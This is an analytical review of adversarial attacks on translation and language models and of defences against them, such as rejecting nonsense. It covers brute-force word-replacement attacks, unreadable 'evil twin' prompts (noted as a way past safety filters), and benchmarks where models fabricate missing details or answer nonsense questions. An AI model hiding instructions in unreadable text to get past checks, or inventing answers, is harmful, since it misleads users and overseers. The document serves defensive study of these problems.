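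The argument would also count against "learn to ignore", which gives two jumbles with no words in common the same output, "Dieser Satz ist nicht korrekt". It is hard to see why a user would mind that. Users also rarely see both sentences. Someone who pastes in a garbled message sees only that message and its translation, and will be glad if the translation conveys what the sender meant. The argument is still right that a translation shouldn't include anything that the source gives readers no reason to believe.

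Besides the invented guitar example, Chaturvedi and colleagues' attacks contain real cases of English words that can correctly share a translation. The attacker changed "God loves her" to "God loves them", and German uses "sie" for both pronouns. It also changed "it" to "He", which can both be "il" in French, and "comical" to "weird", which can both be "komisch" in German. All of these count as replaced words, even though the correct translation may stay the same.

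### What the brute-force sentences keep

In one brute-force example from the supplementary material for *Ignorance is Bliss*, a sentence about the West losing its influence became "One ; default western are quickly loses his impact towel searching worldwide". The attacker replaced 12 of the 13 tokens, but most of the new words are close in meaning to the old ones and in the same order. The three that clearly don't fit, "default", "towel" and "searching", replaced only "the", "in" and "the". If a beginner in English had written this, a good translator would probably translate it as the model did, so the model's unchanged German translation looks a lot like error correction.

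The table gives one interpretation of all six brute-force examples. The last column lists the parts of the unchanged translation that have no basis in the altered English.

| Subject of the sentence | Tokens replaced | Translated words without a basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours without sleep (German) | 18 of 18 | Almost none |
| Comical results (German) | 16 of 17 | The opening "Nun" ("well") |
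| The West's influence (German) | 12 of 13 | Almost none |
| Everything going fine (French) | 7 of 7 | Almost none |
| Creative scraps (French) | 14 of 14 | "gribouille" (roughly "scribble") |
| A level of realism (French) | 13 of 13 | "malgré cela" ("despite that") and "réalisme" |

The sentence about realism is a clear failure. The altered version reads "factions during possibly Happy He hold sums one levels am de counterparts intend". No reader could get "despite that" or "realism" from it, so the French translation makes a claim that the source doesn't contain.

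The sentence about the eight hours suggests why the search finds so many near-synonyms. The model translated the original's "those eight hours and no sleep" as "in diesen acht Stunden" ("in these eight hours") and "ohne zu schlafen" ("without sleeping"). The attacker's version contains "these 8 hour" and "without asleep", which are closer to the German than the original wording. Words with the same translation are the most likely to leave the model's output unchanged, so a thorough search may end up with a rough English version of that output.

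If most of the successful attacks in 2022 were like the one on the West, the 84.0% success rate for the undefended German model greatly exaggerates how often it failed. Six examples are too few to tell whether they were, especially since the researchers picked them as illustrations. The examples are also hard to judge fairly, because an altered sentence looks much more readable to someone who has just read the original.

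Some of the model's translations under the gradient-based attack of 2019 are harder to excuse. The attack changed "They look like the stuff we walk around with" to "Hudson look like the ping we walk fishes with", and the French translation stayed the same. In another case, the model correctly translated the size in "A dome, one of these ten-foot domes" as "3 mètres". The garbled version contained "3 foot", and the model still wrote "3 mètres". Most of the garbled sentence is noise, but the size is readable, and the translation makes the dome more than three times too tall.

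### Research that wants the translation to stay the same

Most research on noisy input, including Belinkov and Bisk's study of misspellings, treats a changed translation as a failure. Cheng and colleagues applied this standard in 2018 when they replaced words with synonyms. The replacements led to wrong translations, so they trained the encoder to represent a sentence and its altered version similarly. In 2019 they reported that models translated sentences with similar meanings differently, and added noisy text to the training data to prevent this.

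By this standard, the model handled the sentence about the West well, since Cheng and colleagues wanted models to withstand changes such as replacing "rapidly" with "quickly" and "influence" with "impact". The unchanged translation therefore counts as a success in one line of research and as a successful attack in another. Each standard is correct for its typical cases, but a search that mixes synonyms with unrelated words produces sentences to which both apply.

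*Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) describes a similar conflict over word order. When the researchers rearranged the words of the source, translation models tended to translate it as if the words were still in their original order, which the paper calls robust behaviour. A faithful model would have reproduced the disorder. According to the paper, the right behaviour depends on what the user needs. For example, a tourist reading a badly written menu wants to know what the dishes are, while a teacher assessing a pupil's writing needs to see the mistakes.

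Typing errors in the input harm the translations of newer models much less than those of older ones. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared four kinds of systems. The OPUS models are small Transformers trained from scratch on one language pair, like the models in the attack studies. NLLB is a larger model for about 200 languages, and Tower and GPT-3.5 are large language models. Peters and Martins added typing errors to between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. They fitted a straight line to the results to estimate how many points each model would lose if every word contained an error.

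The table gives their results for English to French.

| Model | Score on clean text | Two letters swapped | Letter missing | Letter doubled | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

The four models are almost equally good on clean text, so a normal evaluation would miss the difference. None of the three openly available kinds of models had special training for noise. Size doesn't fully explain the improvement either. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB coped about as well as the larger one, but M2M, another multilingual model of nearly the same size, did almost as badly as OPUS.

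This kind of robustness has a drawback for readers who can't check the source. When Peters and Martins swapped letters in French text, NLLB kept producing fluent English as the errors increased, even though its translations got worse. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the fluency of a translation how much of the meaning it had kept.

Peters and Martins also tried a third option besides translating noise or rejecting it, which was to correct the source before translating. When at least half the words were misspelled, a large corrector raised OPUS's English-to-French score by more than 40 points, and on clean text it lowered the score by at most 0.11 points. Correction slightly worsened GPT-3.5's translations. On Reddit posts, it improved 29.2% of Tower's translations and made 34.5% worse.

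These experiments show that translation models have become better at recovering what a careless writer meant, although the experiments don't test word replacement and the models date from about 2022 and 2023. A defence that penalises unchanged translations could undo some of that improvement.

### Recovering meaning from text that people can't read

Language models can also recover meaning from text that looks unreadable. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), researchers scrambled the letters within words and asked models to restore the text. When every word was scrambled, the recovery rate was about 96% for GPT-4, 73% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 37% for text-davinci-003.

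Scrambling the letters inside words destroys less information than it seems to. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) argues that few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored, and that those that do, such as "form" and "from", appear in very different contexts. *Word Form Matters* (2025) finds that language models rebuild scrambled words mainly from the letters and less from the context. An invariance-based attack replaces whole words, so a model that sees "impact" in place of "influence" can't use the letters to recover the original. It has to rely on the meanings of the new words, their positions and the context.

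A more relevant test replaces whole words. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words of English passages with invented ones but kept function words such as "the" and "in" and endings such as "-ed". They then asked GPT-5.1 to translate these passages into ordinary English. On a measure of similarity in meaning, its translations of 150 passages averaged 0.59 against the originals and 0.43 against random passages of the same genre. Models without explicit reasoning did badly or failed altogether.

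This is nearly the reverse of the attack on the West, which kept words related to the content words and destroyed the function words. The passages were also much longer than the attacked sentences, averaging about 557 tokens, and each invented word always stood for the same English word. This repetition gave the model many clues that a single sentence can't provide.

The recovered texts also contain errors that a reader couldn't detect. In Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recovered "88 receptions for 884 yards" and a one-year deal for $12 million in a passage from a new article about American football. But it changed the player's old team from the Dolphins to the Eagles, and it changed "relative mediocrity" to "steady growth", which is nearly the opposite. In a passage about federal law, it changed hearing-aid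 labels to cigarette labels. Lupyan and Yang's instructions discouraged vague placeholders, so some invention was to be expected in these tests. The same is true of a translation model, because it has to put some word in each place.

### Unreadable prompts that work

Some researchers deliberately search for unreadable text that language models treat like ordinary text. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with a readable prompt p* and collected 100 outputs d₁ … d₁₀₀ that a model gave in response. They then looked for another prompt p that made those outputs as likely as possible, by minimising

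−Σ log P(dᵢ | p).

Melamed and colleagues measured success by the average of log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) over outputs d generated from the original prompt, p*. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two prompts give the same probabilities. The loss in the 2019 attack on translation was similar, but it was designed to preserve the likelihood of one output instead of many.

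For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the outputs, was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which is readable but had a divergence of 19.4 and left out the request for two ways. The search's prompt kept that request in the word "két", which is Hungarian for "two", so part of what looks like nonsense to an English reader has meaning.

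Many of these prompts also worked on models that the search hadn't used. GPT-4 scored how well each model's response answered the original prompt, and 75 of 100 prompts got the top mark on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 itself and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. Other models usually translated the sentences from the 2019 attack differently. An altered text that works on many unrelated models is more likely to carry meaning, although different models can also share a shortcut, as Feng and colleagues found with their shortened inputs. Nobody appears to have published a test of the brute-force sentences on unrelated models, though it would take little work.

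Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested more directly whether such text carries information. They wrote short passages about things that don't exist, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and searched for garbled versions that two small models could turn back into the originals. Five other models then answered ordinary questions about the passages, averaging 80% correct on the garbled versions, 98% on the originals, and 54% on versions with the words just shuffled and stray symbols added. On simple arithmetic problems, where the relations between the numbers matter, the corresponding figures were 54%, 88% and 27%.

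Most of the meaning seems to come from original words that survive in the garbled text. When Duan and colleagues kept those words out of the search, performance dropped considerably. They conclude that models identify the keywords and infer their order, particularly after processing the question, which translation models don't have as a guide.

Garbled prompts may depend on more than their keywords. Melamed and colleagues tested whether their prompts depended on a few recognisable words by replacing one token at a time with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the model's behaviour more than it did with ordinary prompts, so even the odd-looking tokens seemed to matter. This result is compatible with the finding about keywords, because a garbled string can depend most on its keywords and still need the rest. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) notes that relatively little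 work has tried to characterise such prompts.

A model's ability to use a text doesn't determine what the model should output. If someone scrambles a message by accident, recovering it is helpful. If someone has hidden instructions in text that people can't read, following them bypasses human checks, and Melamed and colleagues mention this as a way past safety filters. These studies mainly show that people's failure to understand a text is poor evidence that it affects a model only as noise.

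### Recoverable, changed or missing meaning

The right output depends on what a competent reader could learn from the altered text without seeing the original. Inputs fall into three kinds on this basis.

| Meaning of the altered text | What readers would do | Right output | If the translation stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Mostly agree on the original meaning | The original translation, perhaps with a warning | The model is right |
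| Changed | Mostly agree on a different meaning | A translation of the new meaning | The model is wrong, unless the target language hides the change |
| Missing | Disagree or give up | A notice that the text makes no sense | The model is wrong |

The sentence about the West probably has a recoverable meaning, while replacing "He is playing guitar" with "He is playing piano" changes the meaning. The sentence about realism has lost most of its meaning. Some sentences will be mixed, like the one about the dome, where the size has changed and much of the rest is noise. A fixed reply suits mixed sentences badly because it hides the readable part. A system that marks the doubtful words or asks the user what they meant could do better than either defence.

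Of the cases in the table, "learn to deal" pushes the model towards the right kind of output only when the meaning has changed, and "learn to ignore" does so only when the meaning is missing. Both push it towards the wrong kind when the meaning is recoverable.

Only human judgements can separate the three kinds of input. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, show why researchers shouldn't trust their own impression that a sentence is nonsense. People rated 200 sentences from five collections of supposedly impossible or meaningless English on a scale from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), and the average was about 3.9. In one collection of sentences labelled impossible, both raters gave the top score to 36% of the sampled sentences, including "An entangled mammal plays."

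The average rating rose substantially, to about 5.3, when Olsen and Padó had small language models write a situation in which each sentence might make sense. Both raters first gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1, but it got a 6 after one model described lightning that made the objects in a picture seem to run. Olsen and Padó counted 45.5% of the sentences as pure nonsense without context and 24.5% with it. Individual scores were spread almost evenly across the scale, so these counts probably include sentences to which only some raters gave the lowest score.

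Attacked sentences are a different sort of nonsense because most of them are also ungrammatical. But they come from TED talks, so a reader who saw the surrounding sentences might recover many more of them. Raters should therefore see some sentences alone and others in context.

A good study would show people only the altered sentence and ask them to write what they think it means or say that they can't tell. Other people would then judge whether each guess matches the original. Bilingual raters could check whether the unchanged translation also fits the guess, which would deal with cases like "sie" and "il". The study should include randomly jumbled sentences, which readers should not be able to understand, and badly typed ones, which they should. Each sentence would need several readers, because pairs of raters in Olsen and Padó's study agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16.

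A random sample of 100 successful attacks would be enough to estimate the share with a recoverable meaning to within about ten percentage points. If readers recovered the original in half of the successful attacks on the undefended German model, its real failure rate would be about 42% instead of 84%. Some of the 56.8-point reduction from "learn to ignore" would then come from the defended model refusing to translate sentences that people could read.

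## Whether rejection holds on unfamiliar nonsense and spares genuine text

A model trained to reject nonsense may still accept nonsense that doesn't resemble its training examples, or it may refuse genuine text. Making the model stricter usually means it accepts less nonsense but refuses more genuine text. With "learn to deal", the model always translates and never refuses outright, so false rejection is mainly a problem for "learn to ignore".

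### An extra class for meaningless pictures

Image researchers have tried something like "learn to ignore". In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced pictures that people saw as static or abstract patterns but networks labelled as familiar objects, often with more than 99% confidence. Their search changed pictures at random and kept any change that made the network more confident in some label. The more successful version changed a small formula that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, a method that tends to produce symmetrical or repetitive patterns.

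They then added a class for these pictures, retrained the network and ran the search again on the new version. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, this didn't help. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the training images belonged to the extra class, and the search still found meaningless pictures that the network classified as digits with high confidence.

The same method worked much better on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One round of retraining cut its median confidence in the search's best pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the method worked better here because the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. They also had to put about seven times as many pictures in the extra class as in an ordinary one, because the retraining didn't stop the search without this imbalance.

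The retrained network made about as many errors on ordinary photographs as before, but it seems to have learned how the pictures were made more than whether they showed anything. It put in the extra class 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that visitors to a website had bred using the same kind of formula. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned something general about pictures made this way. They are right, but a defence meant to reject only meaningless pictures shouldn't reject recognisable ones because of their style.

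These were early networks, and the search started from scratch instead of trying to preserve an existing output. The success of "learn to ignore" probably depends on how different the nonsense is from genuine input. Jumbled English may be more like the photographs than the digits in this respect, since the defence made most attacks fail. But the results on digits show that further rounds of attack and retraining may not stop the attacks that still succeed.

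### Kinds of nonsense that were missing from training

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) corrupted sentences in nine ways, including sorting, reversing or shuffling the words and replacing the half that mattered least to the model with random ones. Without a defence, RoBERTa mostly gave the same answers as before. On one set of sentence pairs, it judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. When Gupta and colleagues alphabetized the words of the second sentence, RoBERTa kept its answer in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%.

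They compared three remedies. The simplest rejects any input on which the model's confidence is too low. The second first trains the model to be unsure about nonsense, much as Feng and colleagues had done, and then applies a confidence threshold. The third adds an "invalid" class. In the table, the first number in each pair is accuracy on genuine text and the second is the share of nonsense rejected.

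| Task | Accuracy with no defence | Threshold only | Uncertainty training and threshold | Invalid class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 87.3% | 83.4% / 58.0% | 86.1% / 89.2% | 85.4% / 97.1% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 90.9% | 88.0% / 54.7% | 89.7% / 93.5% | 90.9% / 98.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.7% | 90.3% / 29.2% | 90.3% / 88.7% | 90.1% / 95.2% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 89.5% | 89.5% / 36.8% | 88.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 99.8% |
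| Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.0% | 90.4% / 35.8% | 92.7% / 95.4% | 92.8% / 96.4% |

The threshold-only column also gives a rough measure of false rejection. A threshold doesn't change the model's answers, so it can lower accuracy only by rejecting genuine inputs that the model would have got right. On MNLI, it rejected 3.9% of all genuine inputs in this way, and the model still accepted 42% of the nonsense. Gupta and colleagues allowed some of this loss in accuracy by choosing the threshold that caught the most nonsense while keeping accuracy within 3% of its original level on held-out data.

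The invalid class did best overall, losing 0 to 1.9 points of accuracy. This supports training on nonsense with a definite target, as "learn to ignore" does. But uncertainty training also did well, and it is closer to "learn to deal" because it discourages the old answer without specifying a new one. Before any threshold was applied, it reduced the share of answers that stayed the same to about 35% on average. Like Feng and colleagues' method, though, it would be awkward to apply to a translation model.

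All of these tests used the same nine kinds of corruption as the training. To test rejection of unfamiliar nonsense, Gupta and colleagues trained models with an invalid class on one kind of corruption and tested them on the others. The table shows the share of nonsense that each model rejected for four of the nine kinds. "Dropped" means that the least important half of the words is missing. The "phrase-built" sentences come from an older type of translation system trained on too little data, so they contain plausible phrases but are ungrammatical and often off the subject.

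| Trained on | Shuffled | Half replaced | Half dropped | Phrase-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 99.6% | 49.5% | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| Half replaced | 49.2% | 99.1% | 19.3% | 65.2% |
| Half dropped | 94.4% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Phrase-built | 21.3% | 76.6% | 58.6% | 98.6% |

Across all nine kinds, the models rejected an average of 99% of the nonsense they had trained on and 60% of the other kinds. Models trained on one way of disturbing the word order rejected nearly all the nonsense made by most of the other ways. The model trained to reject a sorted copy of the other text in the pair did worst. It caught 1.0% of sentences with half the words replaced and almost none of those built from phrases. It may have learned to check whether the second text has the same words as the first, which is a poor test of whether a text makes sense.

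The results for replaced and phrase-built text are the most relevant part of the table, because an invariance-based attack also replaces words. Its output probably falls between the two, since it keeps related words together as phrase-built text does. A model trained on only one of these kinds missed 23% to 35% of the other. This is a strong reason to train "learn to ignore" models on several kinds of nonsense and hold out at least one for testing. "Learn to deal" may have the same weakness, since it also learns from examples of noisy text, but this experiment didn't test it.

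### An attacker who knows about the rejection

Unfamiliar nonsense can turn up by chance, but an adaptive attacker looks for it. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester knows how the defence works and searches for inputs that get past it. Suppose that f is the translation model, x is the original sentence and x′ is the altered one. The attack succeeds only if the system accepts x′ and

f(x′) = f(x).

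With "learn to ignore", meeting the second condition normally means meeting the first, because a model that gives the original translation hasn't given the dummy sentence. A new search against the defended model therefore tests both at once. A system with a separate detector needs a search that accounts for the detector and the translator together, because running the detector on old attacks shows only that it catches text that wasn't designed to evade it.

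The difference can be large. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of old attack sentences, and that an attacker can find k altered versions of a sentence that all keep its translation. If the detector's decisions were independent, the chance that it would accept at least one version would be

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 64% for 20 versions and 95% for 60. Real decisions aren't independent, so the true figures are probably lower. But the share of attack texts that a detector catches can be much higher than the share of sentences it protects.

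People also need to read the inputs that get past the defence. The more genuine an attacker has to make the text look, the more meaning it may keep, and eventually the original translation may be correct for it. An adaptive attack that ends with a readable paraphrase is therefore not evidence that the defence failed.

"Learn to deal" has no rejection step, so the attacker only has to search again for nonsense that produces the original translation. The tester should still count near-identical translations as successes.

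Published defences for text aren't always tested this way. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (June 2026), reviews four defences based on diffusion, a technique that adds noise to data and then removes it step by step. Three protect text classifiers and one protects models that handle both images and text. The defences try to clean the input instead of rejecting it. One of them, MaskPure, hides random words and has a language model fill the gaps, several times over.

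No published adaptive attack based on diffusion had broken any of the four defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't treat this as evidence of strength and call the defences unaudited, because no attacker who knew the defence had properly tried. Researchers have already broken a similar defence for images with an attack designed for it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey is a two-person narrative review, so it may have missed some work, but it is right to separate defences that have survived attacks from those nobody has attacked.

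Cleaning would also probably be a poor defence against invariance-based attacks. If a language model filled the gaps in a jumbled sentence, it might produce a fluent sentence with a meaning nobody intended. The translation would then look more trustworthy than the source justifies.

### When nonsense is rare

A detector that looks accurate in a test can still be wrong in most of its rejections in use. Suppose a translation service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are nonsensical, and its detector catches 95% of nonsense and wrongly flags 1% of genuine text. The detector rejects 95 nonsensical inputs and 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones, so about 91% of its 1,094 rejections are mistakes.

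In general, let π be the share of inputs that are nonsensical, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of rejections that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs is nonsensical, and a model rejects 95% of the nonsensical inputs and 1% of the genuine ones. Then 8.7% of the inputs it rejects are nonsensical. Catching every nonsensical input would raise that share only to 9.1%, but lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. When nonsense is rare, a developer should therefore usually work on false alarms first.

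The detector prevents 95 misleading translations of nonsense but refuses 999 genuine sentences, so it does more good than harm only if one such translation is more than about 10.5 times as bad as one such refusal. That might be true for medical instructions but seems unlikely for holiday messages. Refusals also add up within a document, so if each sentence had an independent 1% chance of rejection, about a third of 40-sentence documents would contain at least one refusal.

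But if a service were under attack and 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs were nonsensical, the same detector would reject 9,500 of them and 900 genuine ones, so about 91% of its rejections would be correct. A moderation system that attackers flood with jumbled posts could reasonably use a detector that would be a nuisance in an ordinary translation app.

A detector can have a very low false-alarm rate when the nonsense has one distinctive style. Cahill and colleagues' detector for BABEL essays flagged about one in 5,700 real exam responses. At that rate, the service would flag about 17 of its 99,900 genuine inputs. But a defence that also catches unfamiliar nonsense will probably flag unusual genuine text more often.

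"Learn to deal" doesn't refuse any of the 99,900 genuine inputs, but it can translate them worse, which is harder to notice than a refusal. A fair comparison would consider both the refusals under "learn to ignore" and any loss of translation quality under either defence.

### Whose sentences the model rejects

False rejections are unlikely to affect all writers equally. A detector trained on shuffled sentences treats unusual word order as a sign of nonsense. People learning English often carry over the word order of their first language, some dialects have grammar that is rare in training data, and poets arrange and combine words in unusual ways. The detector could reject these writers' text far more often than the average rate.

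Suppose that they produce 5% of the genuine text and that the detector rejects 10% of what they produce. If it rejects only about 0.5% of everyone else's, the overall rate is still 1%, but half of the 999 false rejections would affect this group. Its members would find the service unreliable, while the developers would see a detector that accepts 99% of genuine text.

Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark text as invalid only if it was unnatural and incomprehensible. By majority vote of three, the workers rejected 7.83% of the unaltered sentences. The sentences came without context and half of all the sentences in the study were corrupted, which may have made the workers suspicious. Even so, a detector trained on labels like these could learn to reject genuine text that people find odd.

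People also accepted some of the corrupted text more readily than the trained models did. They judged 79.9% of the phrase-built sentences invalid, whereas a model trained on such sentences rejected 98.6%. So nearly a fifth of the sentences probably made some sense to most people who read them, yet the model rejected them. These are also false rejections, but they count as successes in the defender's own test, which labels every corrupted sentence "invalid".

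To find out whose genuine text is wrongly rejected, an evaluation needs samples from learners, dialect speakers and poets, and it should report the false-rejection rate for each group at the setting the service will use. A defender could add such text, with correct translations, to the training data. That would help the model learn that unusual English isn't always nonsense, but it might also make jumbles that the model accepts easier for an attacker to find.

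A fixed reply saying that a sentence is incorrect could be both useless and insulting to someone who wrote it in their own dialect. A translation with a warning would do less harm when the model is wrong, but it would provide less protection than "learn to ignore" because the reader would still see the doubtful translation.

### Questions that current models should refuse to answer

Current language models face a broader version of the same problem, because users ask them questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary detail. For example, one asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

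Kirichenko and colleagues counted a model as abstaining if it avoided a definite answer, for instance by saying it didn't know or by pointing out what was missing. Performance ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost no abstentions on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. The answers were judged by a small language model whose labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

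Training models to reason step by step made the problem worse. In two comparisons, reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning models usually answer well. When a question left out information, they often invented it. Letting one reasoning model reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but didn't improve its abstention, and sometimes worsened it.

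The models may have detected more than their answers showed, since their reasoning often expressed doubt before they gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to abstain. An instruction describing when to abstain also helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. So part of the failure seems to be in what the models have learned to output, which "learn to ignore" tries to change.

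A model can also lose this behaviour in later training. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through several stages of training and found that abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. They suspect that such rewards favour definite answers. A developer who trains a model to reject nonsense should therefore test it again after every later stage.

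Kirichenko and colleagues report generally high precision, which is the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. This doesn't show that a model will rarely refuse ordinary questions, because precision depends on how common unanswerable questions are. In three of their datasets, they copied each question and removed the necessary information from the copy, so about half of the questions were unanswerable. With that mix, the translation service's detector would have a precision of 99%, compared with 8.7% in the example with 100 nonsensical inputs.

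The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. A newer test, BullshitBench, covers models up to early 2026 and focuses on nonsense written in expert language. In *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, AI Productivity quotes one of its questions, which is about how much a company's quarterly earnings vary with the font weight of its invoices and how much with the colours of its financial dashboards. The question is grammatical and uses real terms, but the comparison makes no sense.

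According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, the second version of the test has 100 such questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Across 88 combinations of models and settings, the share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%.

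Some developers' models have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, less than half of Sonnet 4.6's score. OpenAI's models went from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4, but Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 37%. Larger models tended to do better, with large exceptions. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense. The differences between models of similar size make this plausible, but the scores alone can't show which part of the training was responsible.

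The scores also depend on what counts as success. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique that hasn't been peer reviewed, examined 8,000 of the answers. Its main objection is that a model can notice the nonsense and still fail for engaging with the question. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "fiduciary intensity" isn't a standard legal term, but then built a scoring system for it and got the lowest grade. About 6% of the answers with that grade explicitly flagged a problem.

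Counting those answers as partial recognition would barely change the average scores, so the objection matters more for what the test measures than for the ranking. The low grade also seems fair in many cases, because a user who receives a detailed scoring system will probably use it regardless of the first sentence. Readers could similarly ignore a warning attached to a translation.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects here too. Of 25 models that Ashita Orbis compared at different reasoning levels, 8 scored higher with more reasoning, 11 scored lower and 6 hardly changed. The models that did worse tended to write longer answers, which were more likely to bury or drop the objection. The three graders all agreed on only about 70% of answers, so small differences between models are uncertain.

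All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a program that told every user their question made no sense would score 100%. The results can't show whether the highest-scoring models also wrongly reject strange but sensible questions. Adding 100 genuine questions with equally unusual combinations of terms would make the test much more informative. For example, an economist might have a good reason to ask whether the design of an invoice affects how quickly customers pay.

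The questions in BullshitBench are fluent nonsense, while the jumbles from translation attacks are word salad. A model can often recognise word salad because the words don't fit together grammatically, but it usually needs some knowledge of the subject to recognise fluent nonsense. A translation model that had learned to reject only jumbles would probably accept every question in BullshitBench.

A translation model would be correct to translate fluent nonsense. Someone who asks for a French version of the question about invoices should get one, since the question can be translated even though it has no sensible answer. A chatbot should object to the same question. If "learn to ignore" made a translation model reject fluent nonsense, that would be a false rejection. "Learn to deal" has the more suitable aim for such text, because a translation model should follow the source, however absurd.

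The good scores on BullshitBench are therefore weak evidence of how models handle translation attacks. A model that objects to an absurd question about invoices may still turn a jumbled sentence into fluent French when asked to, because translating is a different task from answering a question. A more direct test would give current models a mixture of word salad, fluent nonsense and unusual genuine sentences, and ask them to translate everything that can be translated.
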